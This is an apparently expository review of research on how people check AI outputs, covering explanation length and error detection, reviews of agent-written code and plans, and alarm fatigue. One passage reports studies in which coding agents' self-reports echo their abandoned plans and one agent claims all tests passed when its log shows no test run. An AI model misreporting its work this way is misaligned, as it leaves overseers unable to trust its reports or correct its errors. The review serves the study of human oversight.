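For a reviewer who has ten minutes and doesn't read from the start, the best length is around 1,000 words. A shorter text omits too much of what the reviewer needs, and the reviewer leaves too much of a longer one unread. With 40 minutes, the best length rises to about 2,700 words. For a reviewer who reads from the start, the best length is as much as they can read in the time, which is 2,000 words in ten minutes.

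These numbers depend on the formula, but a middle length can be best whenever extra words help recognition at first and then help less and less. If the extra words are padding, the shortest version is always best, because padding doesn't help recognition.

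## Do people judge AI answers worse when the explanations are longer?

Longer explanations make people more confident in an AI system's answer, and more detailed ones often make people more willing to accept it. It is much less certain that longer explanations make people miss more errors, because the experiment that tested this most directly had only 24 participants.

Besides detection, researchers measure *confidence*, which is how likely a person thinks the answer is to be right, and *acceptance*, which is whether the person goes along with it.

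The three can change independently. For example, people can accept more answers without detecting fewer errors if the extra answers they accept are all correct.

### Confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 of the 301 participants saw explanations of different lengths. They each read 40 AI answers to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the AI model, and the short ones 24 to 34. A third version had about nine words and gave no reasons, for example "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

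The researchers combined these three lengths with three levels of expressed certainty: "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure". They rotated the nine combinations across the questions so that long explanations weren't paired with easier questions than short explanations were.

Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those without reasons. The data were 25 times more likely if long and short explanations differed in effect than if they didn't, and over 100 times more likely in the same comparison between short explanations and none.

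The extra confidence didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants were more confident in the right one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with the nine-word statements. Guessing would give 50%. The gap between 54% and 57% is probably noise, since the data were about four times more likely if length made no difference than if it did.

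Both figures are low partly because, by design, an answer that began "I am sure" was no more likely to be right than one that began "I am not sure", so the wording misled people about as often as it helped. With the models' ordinary explanations, the figure was 59% to 60%. The models' internal probabilities picked out the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information that was missing from the explanations.

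The explanations differed in content as well as length. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and the right answer was their velocity. The confident long explanation said that the carts move off together and gave a reason for ruling out other options. The confident short one said that velocity "is conserved in collisions", which is wrong, because collisions conserve momentum. Some of readers' extra confidence in long explanations may therefore have been a reasonable response to better reasons.

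Most participants also lacked the knowledge to check the answers. When they answered the multiple-choice questions with the AI's help, they were correct about as often as the AI, and they kept its answer 82% of the time. Longer explanations might help experts more.

The experiment used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are all now old. Current models make fewer mistakes, so the results don't show how often people would be misled today. They are better evidence of how people respond to the length of a text when they can't check its accuracy.

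### Acceptance

Detail can also change people's decisions. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, asked 304 people to judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. Brief responses had one source and one fact, while detailed ones had at least two of each and at least two statistics. Detailed responses in a neutral tone changed people's beliefs the most. But the AI was always right about the factual claims, so following it was a good decision, and participants' accuracy on those claims rose from 63% to 80%.

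In Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues' *The Explanation Makes Sense* (2026), 124 people labelled news articles as left, centre or right, and then saw GPT-4's label with either a brief or a detailed explanation. The odds of them changing their own label were about three times higher with the detailed explanation. AI assistance made people more confident whether or not GPT-4's predictions were reliable. The articles had no objectively right label, only one based on the publisher, so it isn't clear how many of these changes were mistakes.

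*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared people's decisions with known outcomes. Explanations made people rely on the AI more, but their average accuracy didn't improve. People became worse at choosing when to rely on it, and persuasive explanations also slowed them down.

Other experiments found no effect. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding a language model's analysis to an AI recommendation didn't significantly change accuracy or overreliance. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), the length of a chatbot's answers didn't predict how much they persuaded people. But the researchers in that study were testing personal tailoring, not length, and the two changed together.

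### Detection

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge GPT-5's answers to 15 items adapted from a standard critical-thinking test. One item asked whether a statement about free speech depended on a particular assumption. Each answer had a step-by-step analysis followed by a yes or no. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the final conclusion to a wrong one and left the reasoning intact.

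The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words. The researchers sorted them by length and split them into thirds. A statistical model then gave these estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Length of answer | Wrong answers spotted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 29% (15–47%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 19% (12–28%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 21% (7–46%) |

If we take the results at face value, participants who read short answers were slightly more likely to reject a correct answer than a wrong one, so their verdicts were no help in telling the two apart. Participants were much better at both accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones when the answers were of medium length.

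The intervals are wide enough that the true detection rate could be about 40% for all three lengths. There were only 168 judgments of wrong answers (24 people times seven answers), or about 56 for each length.

A bigger problem is that each item had an answer of only one length. The seven wrong answers were split among three length groups, an average of two or three per group, so a single easy item could produce the whole effect. For example, if the medium group had three wrong answers, and participants spotted each of two 35% of the time and the third 92% of the time, the average would be 54%. The contradiction in the third might have been easier to see. The statistical model allows for differences in difficulty between items, but it can't reliably separate difficulty from length with so few items. Steyvers and colleagues avoided this problem by showing every question at every length.

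The split into thirds is somewhat arbitrary. The boundaries depend on which answers happened to be in the set, and two answers that differ by a few words can land in different groups. With 15 items, moving one across a boundary could noticeably change the result. Friedman and colleagues had predicted that medium answers would do best, which makes the pattern a little more credible than one found by searching the data.

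This experiment would still provide little evidence about how people review a forty-page plan. At 200 words a minute, the longest answer, at 150 words, takes 45 seconds to read, while a 20,000-word plan takes 100 minutes. In the search model, there is a best length because reading time is limited. That can't explain the best length in this experiment, because nobody needs to skim 150 words. The seeded errors were also unusually easy to locate because they were always in the last line.

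A comparison between full AI reasoning and a summary of it gives no clear support to either. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates difficult science and maths problems with an AI answer, half of them wrong. Each group of 25 people saw something different alongside the answers. Converted into detection and false rejection rates, the results were:

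| What people saw with the answer | Detection rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 40% |
| The AI's full reasoning | 46% | 25% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 49% | 34% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 42% | 26% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 53% | 32% |

Palod and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Seeing the full reasoning led people to accept more right answers and didn't change how many wrong ones they accepted, which is an improvement. People who saw arguments for and against detected wrong answers at the highest rate, seven percentage points above people who saw no explanation. But each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about a third of the time.

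### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Researchers disagreed about how explanations affect overreliance on AI before chatbots became common. According to Palod and colleagues, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether it was right or wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people check an AI's answer when checking takes little enough effort, so an explanation that makes checking easier can reduce overreliance.

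Both can be right, because explanations differ in what they let the reader check. Suppose an AI system tells a manager that a migration plan is safe. If it adds "the backup test is on page 12 and the deletion is on page 31", the manager can compare the two dates in a minute. Three paragraphs on how the plan follows best practice would take longer to read and wouldn't give the manager anything to check.

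Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested a similar difference. They gave 162 people AI answers to questions about three news articles on endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw an AI-written explanation.

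| What people saw | Seconds per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Overall accuracy | Detection rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 46 | 72% | 86% | 74% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 | 65% | 83% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 87% | 81% | 40% | 2% |

The last two columns are approximate and follow from the published averages. With 30% of answers wrong and a detection rate of *d*, people correctly accept some right answers and wrongly accept 0.3(1 − *d*) of the total. Accuracy counts the same right answers plus the errors caught, 0.3*d*. So

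accuracy − acceptance = 0.6*d* − 0.3.

For the AI explanation, 0.808 − 0.865 gives a detection rate of about 40%.

People who saw the AI explanation missed about 60% of the errors, but their overall accuracy wasn't significantly lower than that of the other groups because they hardly ever rejected a right answer. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong, and people had missed errors and rejected right answers at the same rates, this group would have had the highest accuracy of the three, at 92%. An organisation that tracked only accuracy would then choose the method that let most errors through.

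The group given the whole article had the most to read, but it caught far more errors than the group given the AI explanation. The amount of text therefore mattered less than whether it contained evidence that could contradict the answer. The group given three paragraphs still had that evidence and spent about 13 seconds less per judgment than the group given the whole article. The three paragraphs may work less well for complicated answers. When an answer was a list or a summary, accuracy was highest with the whole article, although its lead over the three paragraphs wasn't statistically significant.

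The experiment probably exaggerates the danger of AI explanations. The researchers asked the AI to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that "a different AI will check the answer". The AI sometimes didn't follow this instruction and explained why the answer was wrong. Participants in this group also couldn't open the article, so they couldn't check the answers independently.

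An explanation may draw people away from the evidence even when they can see it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, with two source documents one click away. People used the documents less when they also had a written explanation, though they went back to the documents when the explanation seemed weak. The paper also cites an earlier experiment in which people clicked on the sources behind an AI answer only 22% to 28% of the time.

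Explanations can help a lot when readers have everything they need in front of them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's prediction got 48.5% right, while people who also saw its explanation got 72.5%, better than the AI's 60%. The group with explanations also recovered from the AI's errors more often than any other group, though only 47.5% of the time. LSAT questions usually test reasoning from a short passage, so readers can compare each step of an explanation with the text. This probably makes the explanations easy to check in the sense Vasconcelos and colleagues meant.

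### Confident tone and missing steps

Longer explanations often have other features, such as a confident tone, that can separately affect whether people detect errors. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one AI explanation each. The explanation gave a moral judgment about a scene in a picture and a short text. The researchers left some explanations sound and put one kind of error into the others.

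| Error in the explanation | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| A missing step | 39% |
| An invented detail | 66% |
| A contradiction | 69% |

Phrases such as "it is evident that" lowered the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with a neutral tone. At that rate, reviewers who caught 60% of errors with a neutral tone would catch about 48%. The researchers checked that changing the tone hadn't changed the length, so length can't explain the result. However, the estimate seems to combine sound and flawed explanations, so some of the drop may come from fewer false alarms.

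A neutral tone did not change how much participants agreed with the AI or trusted it, so a company that surveyed its reviewers' trust in the AI would have missed the effect on error detection. Participants also had to say whether the reasoning contained an error. Most reviewers are never asked this in their daily work, and the question probably made participants more alert.

Shortening an explanation is risky because it can remove a necessary step, and missing steps were the errors that people in this experiment found hardest to notice. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common error in the ordinary reasoning of six AI models.

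### What people say helps them

Reviewers' preferences are a poor guide to which explanations help them. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, with an error deliberately inserted in some examples. The most popular format set out a plan and then carried it out. People using it located 57% of the errors and reported an error in 19% of the sound examples, compared with 95% and 8% for plain step-by-step reasoning.

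The plan's headings may have made the reasoning look easier to check than it was. But the formats also differed in length and wording, and each was judged only 50 times in total. Every participant saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could have noticed an error in one version by comparing it with a correct version they had seen earlier.

Palod and colleagues found a similar mismatch. People rated the one-sided argument for the AI's answer as helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other explanation, but it had the lowest detection rate.

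### The experiment that is still missing

None of these experiments isolates length. Steyvers and colleagues varied it at random, but the longer explanations also gave more reasons. Warren and colleagues changed the content of their explanations but kept them equally long.

*Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that, in real use, every extra 100 words in an AI tutor's answer was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding afterwards. The tutor may have written more for students who were already struggling, so this doesn't establish that longer answers reduced understanding. Concrete elaboration was associated with more understanding, even after allowing for length.

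Friedman and colleagues propose a cleaner test, using 50-, 100- and 150-word versions with the same information. In *Believing the Machine*, Shipton, Hartley and colleagues (2026) plan an experiment on how much ChatGPT-style answers elaborate, but they have no results yet. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that randomly varies length, keeps the content fixed and measures detection.

Such an experiment would need to be much larger than Friedman and colleagues' study. It would need about 385 judgments of wrong answers at each length to have an 80% chance of finding a drop in detection from 50% to 40%, and more if the same people made several of the judgments. It would also have to include texts too long to read in the time reviewers have, because a manager with ten minutes to review forty pages faces that problem.

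## Do people check the plans, code and reports that AI hands them?

Most people check AI work in some way, but often their check could not have revealed the error. They rerun the example that came with the task, see that the tests pass, or skim the plan. They also miss errors in work short enough to read in a minute or two, so length can't be the only cause.

### Checks that miss the defect

In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people each did six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In each task, the agent wrote one function, such as one that calculates what a member owes. Two of the functions were correct. Two had a visible failure, which made the automatic checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. The other two had a *silent defect*, meaning the code passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions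 warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The researchers separate three kinds of oversight, which gave very different pictures of the same reviews:

| Kind of oversight | What it covers | Result for silent defects |
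|---|---|---|
| Perceived | How carefully and successfully people think they checked | Confidence was about equally high whether they fixed the defect or missed it |
| Behavioural | What people visibly did to check, such as running tests or inspecting code | At least one check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of 71 tasks |
| Effective | Whether people found and fixed the defect | 28 of 71 |

Most of the failures happened between the second row and the third. In 23 tasks, participants made only general checks, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 40 tasks they examined a specific risk, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 tasks and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test.

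The billing function shows how a reasonable check can miss a bug. The function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant who tested it with a cancelled charge would have seen the right answer and felt thorough. Only a test with a refund would have exposed the bug, such as a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero.

An organisation would therefore learn very little by asking reviewers how confident they are. Asking how thoroughly they checked worked somewhat better, but only for comparing the same person's checking across tasks. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher, out of 5, on the task where they caught the defect. A person who gave a higher rating than someone else hadn't necessarily checked more.

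Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Repairing a defect also takes time, so this doesn't prove that spending longer helps people detect defects. Participants decided for themselves when to move on, so lack of time probably doesn't explain most of the misses.

A visible failure may make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. That single success may have restored their trust in the agent.

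However, those 11 results came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. Detection rates also ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, although the drop remained significant after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Overall, participants fixed about 40% of silent defects both before and after a visible failure.

Feedback was more clearly associated with better checking. After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done, and their detection rate then rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often in the second half, but their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results correctly more often. Practice and suspicion may each explain part of the improvement, since one participant said the results suggested "a trap in the questions".

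Every task in the experiment involved a single function, so the results show that people can miss most silent defects even when there is little code to read. In interviews, participants said they checked less when the code was too large or unfamiliar to inspect efficiently. This is a reason to expect lower detection in longer code, but the experiment did not vary length to test it. Skill probably mattered too. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people, respectively.

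### Plans and tests as substitutes for reading

Professional developers also replace reading with quicker checks. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers described four shortcuts:

- treating the agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it did;
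- treating passing tests as proof that the code is correct;
- skimming the output and the agent's explanations for signs of trouble;
- trusting the agent when they don't know the technology themselves.

The first three let a developer read something short instead of something long. Reading test results is much faster than reading code, and it can work well if the tests are good. One developer argued that people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests. The weakness of this approach is that defective code can pass its checks, as happened with every silent defect in the programming experiment.

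Relying on the plan is also risky because agents often don't follow it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans, action logs and self-reports from 5,851 recorded sessions in which developers used coding agents. When agents stated a plan, they abandoned an average of 28% of its steps. This was often harmless, since developers were no more likely to change the code later when the agent had departed from its plan. But a developer who reads the plan and not the code may approve steps that the agent never carries out.

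The self-report doesn't reliably correct that impression. On average, it covered about one in eleven of the agent's actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. Some omission is unavoidable, since a report that covered every action would be as long as the log. More worryingly, the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. A reviewer who compares the report with the plan could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent did what it had planned.

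The comparison was coarse because the researchers sorted actions into only six types, such as reading files and running commands. Individual cases are easier to interpret. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but its log showed no test run. A reviewer who used the second and third shortcuts could have accepted that report as proof that the code was correct. Reading the log instead is hard work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), even a log redesigned for finding errors improved people's confidence more than their accuracy.

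The interviews with developers give some support to the idea that long output burdens reviewers. One developer complained that the "volume of code is so high", and others said they had to review everything again after each correction because the agent might have changed something else. If an agent writes 600 lines and the reviewer asks for three corrections, the reviewer may have to read all 600 lines four times, or 2,400 lines in total.

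Many of the developers avoided this problem by giving agents small tasks. They also adjusted how carefully they checked to how much a mistake would matter. One read every line of code for large shared systems because colleagues would ask in meetings exactly how it worked. Others let agents work almost unsupervised on prototypes. This fits the idea that people check when a missed error would have consequences for them.

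The fourth shortcut has more to do with the reviewer's expertise than the output's length. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and said the code "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues did not measure how many errors these habits let through. They regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can fully check, which seems fair, but some are much safer than others. A developer who writes a test for each requirement has another source of evidence in place of reading, while one who reads only the agent's plan still relies on the agent's own account.

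### Reviewing a plan before it runs

Approving a plan should be easier than checking finished work, since plans are shorter and nothing has gone wrong yet. In He, Demartini and Gadiraju's *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used an AI agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight. The agent first wrote a plan of more than ten numbered steps and sub-steps, then carried it out in a simulation. About half the participants could edit the plan. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce the correct outcome.

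Three of the six plans were flawed. The table shows how the 127 people who could read but not edit the plans judged them. These people were in two groups, so most cells in the third column give a range.

| Task | Plan | People who distrusted the plan | Correct outcomes when the agent worked alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Flawed | 11–20% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% |
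| Television repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% |
| Alarm | Good | 3–6% | 95% |
| Flights | Good | 13–16% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Good | 19% | 6% |

On average, people distrusted 13% of the flawed plans and 13% of the good ones, so whether they trusted a plan did not indicate whether it was flawed.

That comparison is a little unfair to the participants. The flawed plan for the credit card payment usually worked anyway, so trusting it was reasonable. The good plan for the trip usually failed because the agent later chose an unsuitable itinerary, which nobody could have predicted from the plan.

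The clearest test is the currency exchange, where the user asked for two transactions but the plan put both into one step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction. At least 80% of the people who read this plan still trusted it.

Letting people edit the plan raised the share of correct outcomes for the currency exchange only from 0% to 10–13%, even though the editing instructions explained the rule about one action per step. For the alarm, which started with a good plan, editing lowered the share of correct outcomes from 89–95% to 75–82%.

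He et al. suggest that the plans misled people because they looked plausible, with a clear structure that covered most of the request. That resembles the idea that reviewers treat fluent detail as a sign of competence, but the study didn't include rough or vague plans for comparison. It also didn't vary the length of the plans, although one participant called the plan "far, far too detailed". Participants had little to lose, since each high-quality plan or correct result earned them a bonus of only five pence. The agent used GPT-3.5, so its mistakes may have been cruder than those of current agents, but most people still accepted them.

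Plans may help in a way that doesn't depend on people spotting errors. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people used four oversight methods to supervise agents that operate websites. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based methods, but these methods did much less to improve people's success in correcting such actions once they were visible.

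One possible explanation is that planning with a person gives the agent clearer instructions, so there are fewer problems for reviewers to catch. An organisation that counted only incidents would see an improvement and might wrongly conclude that its reviewers had become more alert. Chen and colleagues also found that stepping in depended on people recognising that a risky moment needed their judgment. A long stream of routine steps could plausibly hide such a moment, but the experiment compared methods of oversight, not amounts of text.

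### AI-written code changes in public projects

Public software projects keep records of how people handle AI-written code outside the laboratory. A developer or an AI agent proposes a change in a *pull request*, which other people can comment on, correct, reject, or *merge* into the project. These records are large, but they don't show whether a reviewer who left no comment read the code.

The size of the changes can't explain much of why people treat agents' code differently from human code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found a negligible difference between the number of lines that agents and humans changed. Projects merged agents' changes somewhat faster, but that difference was also negligible overall. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the median time to merge was shorter for agents' changes in every month studied. Faster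 merging could mean less careful review or simpler changes.

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests by AI agents, including some that were never merged. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, however, 71% of the agents' pull requests had a review, a slightly higher share than for those written by people.

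However, AI also did much of that reviewing. Among reviewed pull requests in these shared projects, a person took part in reviewing 42% of those written by agents and 47% of those written by people. So only about 30% of all agents' pull requests (0.71 × 0.42) had a recorded human review, compared with at most a third of those written by people. When people commented on agents' code, 26% of their comments were instructions to an agent, such as a command to fix something, compared with under 2% for human code.

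Projects seem to be getting more careful. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, 34% of projects merged every agent-written change without a recorded review in May 2025, but only 13% did so in February 2026. Projects that skipped reviews did so selectively, merging 69% of agents' changes to tests without review but only 25% of bug fixes. This looks more like a decision about where to spend limited time than blind trust. But it assumes that tests matter less, which is risky when developers treat passing tests as proof that code is correct.

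People may comment on an AI agent's code without editing it or asking for changes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) studied agents' pull requests that had at least one human comment. The researchers inspected 364 merged ones by hand and, in 288 of them, found no sign that a reviewer had asked for revisions or edited the code. The reviewers could have approved these without checking them properly, or the code could have been good enough to accept as it was.

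*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds are evidence of a higher workload, but they don't necessarily catch more defects.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites two studies in which projects merged larger agent-written changes less often than smaller ones, and in one of them this held for every agent examined. These results suggest that length alone does not turn approval into a formality.

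But a lower approval rate doesn't mean that reviewers catch a larger share of the errors. Suppose 10% of small changes and 40% of large ones are faulty, and that reviewers stop 80% of the faulty small changes, 50% of the faulty large ones, and no sound changes:

| Size of change | Faulty | Detection rate | Approved | Faulty among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 80% | 92% | 2% |
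| Large | 40% | 50% | 80% | 25% |

Reviewers in this example approve fewer large changes, but they also miss more of the faults in them, and a quarter of the large changes they approve are faulty. Real projects may also turn down large changes without reading them. The studies cited in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* found that people often abandoned rejected pull requests, and that most rejected pull requests were closed without any comment on a line of code.

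None of these datasets contains seeded errors, so they can't show how the share of errors reviewers catch changes with the length of the output. They do show that long changes don't get automatic approval, at least in public projects where maintainers are free to reject or ignore them. An employee who has to approve an agent's work by the end of the day may not have that freedom.

### A long report and short messages

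In 2025, Deloitte Australia delivered a 237-page report to the Australian government on a computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. The Associated Press reported that October that the report cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after publication. A corrected version disclosed the use of a generative AI model, and Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000. The government department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

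Length may well have contributed to reviewers missing the errors. Checking 140 references at a minute each would take more than two hours. But an invented reference looks just as real in a two-page memo. Rudge recognised one because it credited a law professor with a book outside the professor's field, so knowledge of the subject mattered more than reading every page. The public accounts don't establish how much time the reviewers had or which pages they read. Without comparable reports whose errors reviewers caught, a single failure isn't enough to distinguish the effect of length from that of misplaced trust.

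Checking sources isn't routine in everyday use either. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed replies to 368,644 chatbot answers that contained something checkable. In 28.7% of cases, users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in their next message. About 32% of the answers appeared to appeal to an outside authority, such as research or experts, though the detection was imprecise and the true share may be closer to 21%. Only 1.3% gave a web address.

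These figures probably understate how often people check, since someone can look up a claim without telling the chatbot. They also leave out people who stopped replying. Biswas and Lin adjusted for answer length but did not study its effect, so their results are evidence about habits of trust. Those habits varied widely. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers.

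Patient messages are a better test of whether errors get through only when AI outputs are long. Some doctors now receive an AI-written draft when a patient writes to them, and can edit it before sending. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors a series of simulated messages with drafts, four of which contained deliberate errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors. They sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and only one doctor dealt with all four errors.

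Drafts like these are short. They averaged 169 words, less than a minute's reading, in *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with cancer doctors. The doctors in the first experiment therefore probably had time to read the drafts in full. More likely reasons they missed the errors are trust in the draft, the effort of checking it against the patient's record, and the number of messages waiting.

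Long outputs could still make reviews worse, since a reviewer may not have time to read them in full. But shortening the messages further would probably help little unless it also made the facts easier to check.

The cancer doctors' own replies to patients averaged 34 words. When they edited AI drafts instead, their replies averaged 160 words, almost as long as the drafts.

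## What does research on alarm fatigue show about repeated approvals?

Even short messages can tire reviewers if there are enough of them. Hospital staff who hear many patient-monitor alarms that need no action may respond more weakly or slowly to later ones, which is called *alarm fatigue*. People who approve an AI agent's actions one at a time seem to develop something similar, but alarm research is less useful for understanding how people review one long report.

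### Why people stop responding

Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one may apply to the same person:

- *Habituation*: people react less to a signal the more often they meet it, even if it is always right.
- *Learned distrust*: people notice that an alarm is usually wrong, and respond to it less often or more slowly.
- *Overload*: more signals arrive than people have the time or attention to sort.

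Habituation, distrust and overload suggest different remedies. Changing a warning's appearance should reduce habituation, but it wouldn't make staff trust an unreliable alarm. Staff who distrust alarms need more accurate ones, and overloaded staff need fewer alarms or more colleagues. Removing useless alarms should help in all three cases, so a hospital where this works still won't know why staff had been ignoring alarms.

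### Alarms on hospital monitors

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million, most of them silent on-screen messages. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms that signalled abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. Even true alarms often needed no action. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

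Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital. They measured how long a nurse outside the room took to check on a patient after a potentially critical alarm. They then compared that time with the number of alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours that had needed no action. A statistical model gave these response times:

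| Earlier alarms that needed no action | Intensive care | Ordinary ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill their patients were. The nurses may also have come to distrust a particular monitor because one child's sensor kept slipping, rather than becoming less attentive in general.

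Some of the delay may have been reasonable. On the ward, only 1% of the alarms about patients' condition needed action. A nurse who ran to every one would make about 100 trips for each alarm that needed action, and would have less time for other patients.

A later study by the same group suggests that nurses still distinguish between alarms. They responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Response times also rose by 15% with each hour of a nurse's shift. At that rate, a response that takes 4 minutes at the start of a shift would take about 12 minutes eight hours later. Tiredness alone could explain this increase, without any effect of alarms.

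### Harm to patients

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of which were fatal. Its *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013) describes one death, taken from a newspaper report. A man in intensive care had a rising heart rate and falling blood oxygen, and both set off alarms, but staff responded only after an hour, when another alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing.

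The Joint Commission calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor but gives no count for it. The factors it does count include alarms that someone had wrongly turned off (36 events), missing or inadequate alarm systems (30), and alarms that staff couldn't hear everywhere (25). An alarm that staff can't hear is a different problem from one they have learned to ignore. Hospitals report most of these events voluntarily, so the figures can't show how often alarm fatigue kills patients. The Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, still include requirements for alarm safety.

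Alarm fatigue is also difficult to measure. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers haven't agreed on a method and lack evidence on how closely fatigue follows the number of alarms. Some clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* felt less fatigue from poor alerts because they didn't rely on them. A survey might therefore find little fatigue even in a hospital where everyone ignored the alerts.

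### Drug alerts and reminders

Prescribing software warns doctors when two drugs may interact or when a patient has an allergy. Doctors override 49% to 96% of alerts, according to earlier research cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). Many overrides are correct because the doctor knows something about the patient that the software doesn't. Others have led to serious harm, including deaths. An override rate therefore has the same weakness as an approval rate, because it counts good and bad decisions together.

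Ancker and colleagues tested whether overload or habituation explained alert fatigue, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records contained about 326,000 drug alerts and 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as flu vaccinations. If overload was the problem, clinicians would accept fewer reminders when they had more work, more complicated patients or more repeated reminders. If habituation was the problem, they would often accept a new reminder at first and then gradually stop.

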